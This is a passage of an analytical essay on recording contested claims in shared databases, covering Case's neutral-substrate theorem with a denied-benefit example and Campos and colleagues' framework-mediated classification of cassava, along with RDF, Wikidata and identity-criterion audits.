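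The logic also does not determine which view should prevail, and the benefits office must either pay Maria or refuse her. Paying whenever at least one standpoint supports the claim would favour the budget definition in her case, while requiring all of them to support it would favour the address. Gorczyca and Strass leave the choice of treatment to the patient or the doctor, who may consider how much they trust each medical community. In the tomato case the court chose the culinary view, which Leisegang and colleagues represent by making the legal standpoint a sharper version of the culinary one. No reasoner could have derived that line from the botanists' and cooks' views.

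## Shared records that leave classification and judgment open

Standpoint logic can attribute conclusions to people who never drew them, because it reasons from their definitions. Two more modest proposals from 2026 store what each party claimed and require the parties to agree only on reference, that is, on which person, thing or event they are discussing. One deals with disputes about causes and responsibility, and the other with disputes about what a thing is.

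### A denied benefit recorded in two ways

In *Neutral Substrates*, the computer scientist Denise Case (2026) considers an automated system that refuses somebody a benefit. Suppose a model gave an applicant, Joseph, a risk score of 82, and the benefits office refused his claim on 3 March under policy 12. The office holds that the score caused the refusal and the policy justified it. Joseph's adviser thinks that a caseworker had already decided to refuse him, and that the policy does not cover people in his position.

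The office could store its account in either of two forms:

| | Entered as fact | Attributed to a source |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The score caused the denial. | The office asserts that the score caused the denial. |
| Justification | Policy 12 justified the denial. | The office asserts that policy 12 justified the denial. |

Both forms also identify Joseph, the model, the score, the decision, its date and the policy. If the database contains the entries in the middle column, the adviser cannot add his own view without creating a contradiction. He can accept the entries in the right-hand column because he agrees that the office made those claims. He can then add a claim under his own name. A regulator could use the same entries to check whether the office had met a duty to disclose its reasons.

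Leaving out the office's account would also avoid the contradiction, but then nobody could hold the office to its reasons. Case counts this as a failure too, because people keep such records partly to preserve contested claims.

In Case's notation, Asserts(*x*, φ) means that a source *x* asserts the claim φ. The source can be a person, an institution or a document. A database can contain Asserts(*x*, φ) without containing φ.

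An auditor cannot tell the two forms apart by searching for suspicious words, because Case's test is how a field works in the system, whatever its name. A field named "reason" is harmless if everyone who uses it understands that it holds the reason the office gave. But a field named "status" is harmful if one of its values is "overpaid through claimant's fault" and other programs treat that value as established.

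The techniques are old, as Case acknowledges. Reification turns a statement into an item that other statements can describe, so a database can give "the score caused the denial" an identifier and then record who claimed it and when. A standard web ontology already exists for recording provenance, or where something came from, by linking content to the people and activities that produced it. Case adds a condition on which statements people may put in the shared part of a record if everyone is to be able to use it.

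### When a shared record is neutral

Case calls the shared part of a record its substrate, written *S* here. The interpretive frameworks that people apply to it are documented positions on causes, responsibility or norms. Below, *S* ⊢ *p* means that *p* can be derived from *S*, *S* ∪ *F* combines the substrate with a framework *F*, and ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
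| Admissible framework | It is consistent (*F* ⊬ ⊥), identifies the evidence, source or rule behind its claims, and has a named source, a documented scope and a citable basis. |
| Referential commitments (*R*) | The entries that fix what the record is about, such as identifiers, types, times, provenance and the relations between them |
| Permitted attribution | A statement Asserts(*x*, φ) for which *R* already settles who made the claim, on what occasion, and what they claimed |
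| Extension stability | *S* ∪ *F* ⊬ ⊥ for every admissible framework *F* |
| Interpretive non-commitment | If *S* with one admissible framework entails *p*, and *S* with another entails ¬*p*, then *S* alone entails neither. |

A substrate is neutral if it has both extension stability and interpretive non-commitment. The frameworks may contradict one another, as the office's and the adviser's do, as long as each is consistent with the shared record.

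Case proves that a substrate is neutral if it contains nothing except referential commitments and permitted attributions. The proof assumes "referential common ground", which means that *R* ∪ *F* ⊬ ⊥ for every admissible framework *F*. It has three steps:

1. By definition, *R* already entails every permitted attribution. Adding the attributions to *R* therefore produces no new conclusions.
2. If *S* and some framework *F* entailed a contradiction, *R* and *F* would entail it as well, and the assumption rules that out. So *S* has extension stability.
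3. Suppose that *S* entailed a claim *p* that one framework supports and another denies. Combining *S* with the framework that denies *p* would then produce a contradiction, which step 2 excludes. For the same reason, *S* cannot entail ¬*p*. So *S* has interpretive non-commitment.

The assumption has to hold for all the referential commitments together. Suppose a record states that the office posted a letter on 3 May and that Joseph received it on 2 May. A framework that assumes letters arrive after people post them is consistent with either entry alone but not with both.

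The proof depends mostly on this assumption, which is very strong. An admissible framework has to be consistent with itself, but not with the record. If Joseph's adviser finds a refusal letter postmarked 1 March, he can document a consistent position, with evidence, that the office refused the claim before 3 March. His position is admissible but contradicts the date in the record, so there is no longer any common ground and the proof doesn't apply. The assumption also covers frameworks that nobody has written yet, so no designer could check them all.

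Case accepts that the assumption can fail and offers no general procedure for testing it. When parties dispute an entry of this kind, the remedy is to attribute it as well, by recording that the office's log gives the date as 3 March. In practice, an office can test its record only against the positions it knows about, and it should name them when it claims to be neutral.

Types need particular care because they count as referential commitments. Maria's office could not enter "household member" as Tom's type, since a tenants' union that defines a household by its budget would derive the opposite. The office could enter that Tom lives at the address and earns 900, and that it asserts he is a member. If an engineer overlooked this distinction, the theorem would not reveal the mistake because, as Case notes, it does not by itself show that the referential commitments are free of causal and normative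 claims.

### From an impossibility to a sufficient condition

The first version of the article appeared in January 2026 as *The Ontological Neutrality Theorem* and made a stronger claim. It argued that a record cannot be neutral if its foundation contains any causal or normative claim. Roughly, some admissible framework will deny that claim, and combining the framework with the foundation will produce a contradiction.

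The proof's weak point is the premise that some framework will always deny the claim. Structural Explainability's *Neutral Substrate (NS)* documents a version of the proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Its axioms include "framework relativity" and "neutral primitives undisputed". The computer confirmed that the theorem follows from the axioms, but this is not evidence that people disagree about every causal claim, or that they agree about whatever the proof classifies as neutral.

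Some causal claims are undisputed. If a power cut stopped the office's server for an hour, probably nobody will deny it, so entering it as fact would contradict no one. People can also decline to accept a claim without denying it. An auditor who thinks there is too little evidence about Joseph's score may object to entering as fact that the score caused the refusal. But her view does not imply that the score didn't cause it, so her position is logically consistent with the claim. The current version therefore concedes that a merely contested interpretation "has not thereby been proved incompatible" with a neutral record.

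A version between these two claimed that designers can guarantee neutrality in advance only if they adopt the restriction. But it defined such a guarantee as one that follows from the record containing only permitted entries, so any record with other entries failed by definition. The current version drops this claim too. Designers who want to promise neutrality in advance now need separate grounds, and Case gives none for the denied benefit.

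The glossary of an earlier version stated that causal and normative claims vary between frameworks, but that the existence and identity of things do not. The current version instead treats agreement about identity as an assumption that may be false.

An engineer can still follow the original advice and attribute every contested claim. The advice is now a precaution that she can weigh against its drawbacks, and a record that does not follow it is not necessarily biased.

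### A plant and a relative

Joseph and the office disagree about why something happened, but other disputes are about what a thing is. Botanists classify cassava, a root crop, as the plant species *Manihot esculenta*. For the Ashaninka, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, it is a non-human person with a soul and ties of kinship, according to Campos, D'Almeida and Campos (2026) in *A Formal Approach to Ontological Pluralism in Knowledge Representation through Framework-Mediated Classification*.

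They want to avoid two ways of recording this. An engineer could enter the botanical classification as fact and the Ashaninka one as a belief, which would rank the botanical one higher. Or she could create two entries, "botanical cassava" and "Ashaninka cassava", which would suggest that the two groups are talking about different things.

Campos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement over categories. In conceptual pluralism, people describe a thing differently but agree about its basic nature. One person may call a car a vehicle and another may call it a machine, but both regard it as an artefact. In structural pluralism, people disagree about the basic nature itself, so their categories occupy incompatible places in their hierarchies. For example, some people regard cassava as a plant and others regard it as a person, and these categories belong to different branches.

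Whether a disagreement is structural can depend on who built the hierarchy. Campos and colleagues write that in the Ashaninka model cassava is "not merely a plant", and name its class *SpiritualPlantBeing*. Both phrases suggest that the Ashaninka may accept that cassava is a plant and also hold that it is a person. The incompatibility would then come from an axiom on the botanical side, Plant ⊓ Person ⊑ ⊥, which states that nothing is both a plant and a person. If a builder removed that axiom, the two descriptions would be compatible, though they would still differ greatly on how people ought to treat the plant.

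The aim of representing both views without ranking them comes from Two-Eyed Seeing, a principle of the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people of eastern Canada. Bartlett, Marshall and Marshall described it in 2012, after using it in science education and research. The principle is to learn to see with one eye the strengths of Indigenous knowledge and with the other the strengths of Western knowledge, and to use both eyes together for everyone's benefit. Campos and colleagues take from it the requirements that each system of knowledge keep its own assumptions and standards of validity, and that neither be subordinate to the other. The principle does not specify how to build a database, so they had to design the mechanism themselves.

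### Classification through a framework

Campos and colleagues build their three-level model with the Unified Foundational Ontology, an upper ontology. The bottom level contains the *Referent*, the thing in the world. They assume only that it is one particular thing. The middle level contains the types that each framework defines, such as *BiologicalPlant* and *SpiritualPlantBeing*. The top level records which framework each type belongs to.

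The model never connects cassava directly to a type. It uses a relator, which is something that exists by connecting other things, as an employment contract connects a worker and a firm. Here each relator is a classification:

| Classification | Thing classified | Framework | Type assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ | cassava | botany | BiologicalPlant |
| *k*₂ | cassava | Ashaninka cosmology | SpiritualPlantBeing |

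If an engineer entered Plant(cassava) and Person(cassava) as facts, the axiom that nothing is both would make the ontology inconsistent. The two rows above are consistent with that axiom, because neither entails that cassava is a plant or that it is a person. Case's attributions avoid contradiction in the same way.

Both methods gain this consistency but lose some inferences. If the Ashaninka framework contained a rule that nobody may waste the body of a relative, a reasoner could not apply it to cassava from the second row alone. Someone would first have to select the Ashaninka framework and turn its classifications into ordinary statements. In standpoint logic, such conclusions follow automatically.

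### What happens in RDF and Wikidata

RDF, the basic web standard for linked data, stores information as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "cassava, instance of, plant". Programs normally treat any triple in a collection as true without qualification. RDF also has no built-in notion of a role, so it cannot distinguish what a thing always is from what it is only as a participant in some relation. For example, being classified by botanists is a role that cassava plays in the original model, but it becomes another type in RDF.

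Campos and colleagues consider two ways to add a point of view. Reification makes each triple a claim, but programs written to read triples as facts may then have to follow chains of contradictory claims. Named graphs put triples into labelled groups. A group could be labelled "Ashaninka cosmology", but a program would need further instructions to treat it as a point of view and not just a way of sorting the data.

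Wikidata, the public database connected with Wikipedia, offers a partial solution with qualifiers, extra fields that add context to a statement. Campos and colleagues sketch an entry but do not add it to the site. It states that cassava is an instance of "Ashaninka classification of cassava". One qualifier gives the assigned type as "relative", and another gives the framework as Ashaninka cosmology.

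The sketch has a logical flaw. "Instance of" means that a thing belongs to a class, so the entry states that cassava is a classification. A new relation such as "has classification" would fit the original model better. Equal treatment would also require editors to change the botanical entries. If "cassava is a plant" remained unqualified and only the Ashaninka view had a framework attached, a program would treat botany as fact and cosmology as opinion, which is the ranking the researchers wanted to avoid.

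Even the simplified version would let a user ask which classifications of cassava exist, which cosmology each belongs to, and what nature each assigns to it. An auditor could run the same query on the database behind a farming program to learn whether its builders had entered any classification besides the botanical one.

### Whether both frameworks mean the same cassava

Both proposals depend on people referring to the same thing. Campos and colleagues assume that botanists and the Ashaninka are talking about the same cassava, but two of the anthropologists they cite give reasons to doubt this.

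Mario Blaser discusses a dispute between the Innu, another Indigenous people of eastern Canada, and a provincial government over what the government calls caribou and the Innu call *atîku*. He argues that the two names refer to different, though related, things, because different practices bring them into existence. Eduardo Viveiros de Castro describes an Amazonian view on which all kinds of beings see themselves as people but see different worlds. A jaguar, for example, sees cassava beer where humans see blood. He contrasts this view with the familiar idea of one nature that cultures interpret differently.

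Campos and colleagues answer that the referent is the point where these natures meet. They compare it to a boundary object, like the maps and specimens that Star and Griesemer studied at the Berkeley museum, and add that they do not intend to pursue the philosophical questions. But a meeting point is one thing that exists before anyone classifies it, and Blaser denies that there is such a thing. Giving caribou and *atîku* a single *Referent* in a database would mean accepting the government's position on that question.

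The premise also leaves unclear which individual the parties share. Growers propagate cassava by planting pieces of stem, so a botanist could count ten cuttings from one stem as ten plants or as one clone. Suppose an Ashaninka gardener regards all the cassava in her garden as a single relative. If the botanist reports that plant 7 has died, the gardener may not agree that any individual has died. An entry for cassava in general hides this difference because it doesn't record individuals.

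The three researchers in the cassava study worked from published literature and decided that the referents were the same. They state that representing Indigenous knowledge accurately would require dialogue with Indigenous communities, which was outside their study's scope. Their example shows that the mechanism can hold two classifications without contradiction, but it is not evidence that the Ashaninka would accept the arrangement.

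Case answers the objection more directly by conceding it. If admissible frameworks disagree about when two references mean the same thing, a record that takes either position is not neutral. The record must instead attribute the claim of identity to whoever makes it. A record about the animals could have separate entries for caribou and *atîku*, with a note that the province asserts they are the same and the Innu deny it. This goes further than standpoint logic, whose fixed names do not allow disagreement about identity.

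Yet attribution also needs some shared reference, because people have to agree on who made a claim and what it was. They may have to rely on documents for this. The Innu and the province could agree that a letter exists and contains certain words, even if they cannot agree on what its nouns refer to. That would be enough to record their dispute, but they would still be unable to agree on a count of the animals.

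### Checking which rule of sameness a system applies

Disputes about identity also arise in ordinary administration. Case (2026), in *Referential Regimes*, compares criteria that people might use to decide whether something is still the same after a change:

| What people want to track | Possible criteria | A change on which the criteria may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | its content, or its structure | Officials renumber its sections but keep its requirements. |
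| The area a rule covers | the cases it includes, or its internal organisation | Officials split one reporting district into two. |
| A physical thing | the object, or the place it occupies | A laboratory moves to another building. |

Case gives no method for finding the right criterion, and notes that neither a stable label nor an unbroken history establishes that two records concern the same thing. An auditor can still check whether a system follows the criterion its operators declared.

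*Operational Identity*, by Case (2026), shows how, using three records of a reporting rule. Record *r*₀ is the original. In *r*₁, someone has added subsections and renumbered the rest without changing the content. In *r*₂, someone has reworded a sentence of the original for clarity, changing neither content nor structure. The operators declare that a rule stays the same as long as its content does. But their software has a version number that goes up with every edit, and it treats each new number as a new rule. The criteria group the records as follows:

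| Criterion | Groups |
|---|---|
| Same content (declared) | {*r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂} |
| Same structure | {*r*₀, *r*₂}, {*r*₁} |
| Same text (applied by the software) | {*r*₀}, {*r*₁}, {*r*₂} |

*r*₀ and *r*₁ alone are enough to show a mismatch, since the declaration treats them as one rule and the software treats them as two. If each of the three versions had received ten complaints, a search by rule would return three rules with ten complaints each instead of one with thirty. No individual record would be false, the edit history could be complete, and a reasoner would find no contradiction.

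The auditor can report this without deciding what makes a rule the same. She can also prevent a poor repair. If she compared only *r*₀ and *r*₁, she might conclude that the software identifies rules by their structure and advise the operators to declare structure as the criterion. But the software would still separate *r*₀ from *r*₂, even though they have the same structure. The operators could instead disconnect the version number from the rule's identity, or decide that every change of wording should create a new rule and justify that choice. Case's audit does not choose between these repairs.

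A system that passes may fail later even if nobody has changed it. Suppose two records have no known connection, so both the declaration and the software treat them as separate rules. If someone then finds that one was a revision of the other with the same content, they count as one rule under the declaration, and the software is wrong to keep them separate. A pass also covers only the mechanisms the auditor examined. If the operators told her that the version number controls what users see on the screen, but not that it also determines a rule's identity, she could approve the system that produced the mismatch.

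### Who lacks a citable position

Under Case, a framework is admissible only if it cites evidence and has a named source, a documented scope and a citable basis. A ministry can meet these conditions easily, but they are harder for a claimant without a lawyer, an employee who is afraid to give her name, or a community that passes on its knowledge by speech and practice.

Case states that this gate "is not neutral". The reply is that the conditions only make each position identifiable and citable, and do not judge whose claims are right. That is a reasonable purpose, since nobody can answer a position whose content keeps changing. But it does not help people who lack the means to document their positions.

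The exclusion is narrower than it appears, because an attribution's source must be identifiable but does not have to be an admissible framework. If Joseph tells the office that it refused him because of his surname, the office can record that he said so, even if he has no evidence. An anonymous letter can also be a source, because the office can identify the letter without identifying its writer.

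People without a documented framework lose protection, because a record counts as neutral if it is consistent with every admissible framework, and designers need not consider whether it contradicts anyone else's views. Suppose an Indigenous community regards cassava as a person but has never written this down. A database that contained "no plant is a person" as fact could pass as neutral if no documented framework denied it. If somebody later documented the community's view, the database would turn out not to have been neutral, but by then a ministry might have relied on it for years.

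An office could reduce this problem by paying someone to record oral testimony and letting the speakers correct the record, but it would still have to decide whom to interview. The cassava study has no formal gate, but its Ashaninka framework also reached the model through documents other people wrote. Neither proposal gives the people described a right to revise their entry, which is the authority Mushkani's audit checks for.

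The gate also admits some positions too easily. A company can write a consistent framework with a named author and cite a discredited study in it. Case would record any objection to the study's quality as another attributed claim, in the same form as the company's position, and a reader in a hurry might think the two were equally well supported.

### Reaching a finding

Joseph's file records that the office asserts one thing and his adviser another, but a tribunal must still decide whether to pay him. According to Case, a neutral record is meant to supply material that others can judge, and does not determine causal truth, liability or compliance.

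The attributed claims can support some findings by themselves. Suppose the office told Joseph in March that the score caused the refusal, and told a court in September that a caseworker had decided without seeing the score. An auditor can report that the office gave two incompatible accounts, whichever is true. She could not have done so if the office had stored its March explanation as a fact and overwritten it in September.

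Other findings need facts that the parties share. Suppose the record shows that the model produced Joseph's score on 5 March, two days after the refusal. Since causes come before their effects, the auditor can conclude that the score did not cause the refusal. If the office accepts that causes come first but still maintains that the score caused the refusal, its position contradicts the record. The entry that most helps the auditor makes the record non-neutral by Case's definition, because the office's framework is consistent with itself and has a documented basis.

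The office could restore neutrality by requiring the record to attribute the date to the model's log. The record would still contain the evidence, but the auditor would have to decide whether to trust the log. A party with something to hide could dispute one date after another until the shared record contained little besides attributions. An auditor therefore needs her own standard for when a dispute over a fact is serious, and she should state it in her report because a neutral record cannot include it as an agreed rule.

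The cassava model leaves a similar decision open. If a farming program told an Ashaninka village to burn a diseased crop, an auditor with both classifications on file could find that the program had considered cassava only as a plant. She could accept the botanists' evidence identifying the virus and still ask the villagers how they ought to treat a sick relative. If burning were the only way to save the neighbouring fields, somebody would have to choose between those fields and the duty to the relative. Campos and colleagues reject any ranking of the two frameworks, so their model gives no guidance on that choice. Any recommendation the auditor made would enter the record as one more claim, under her name.
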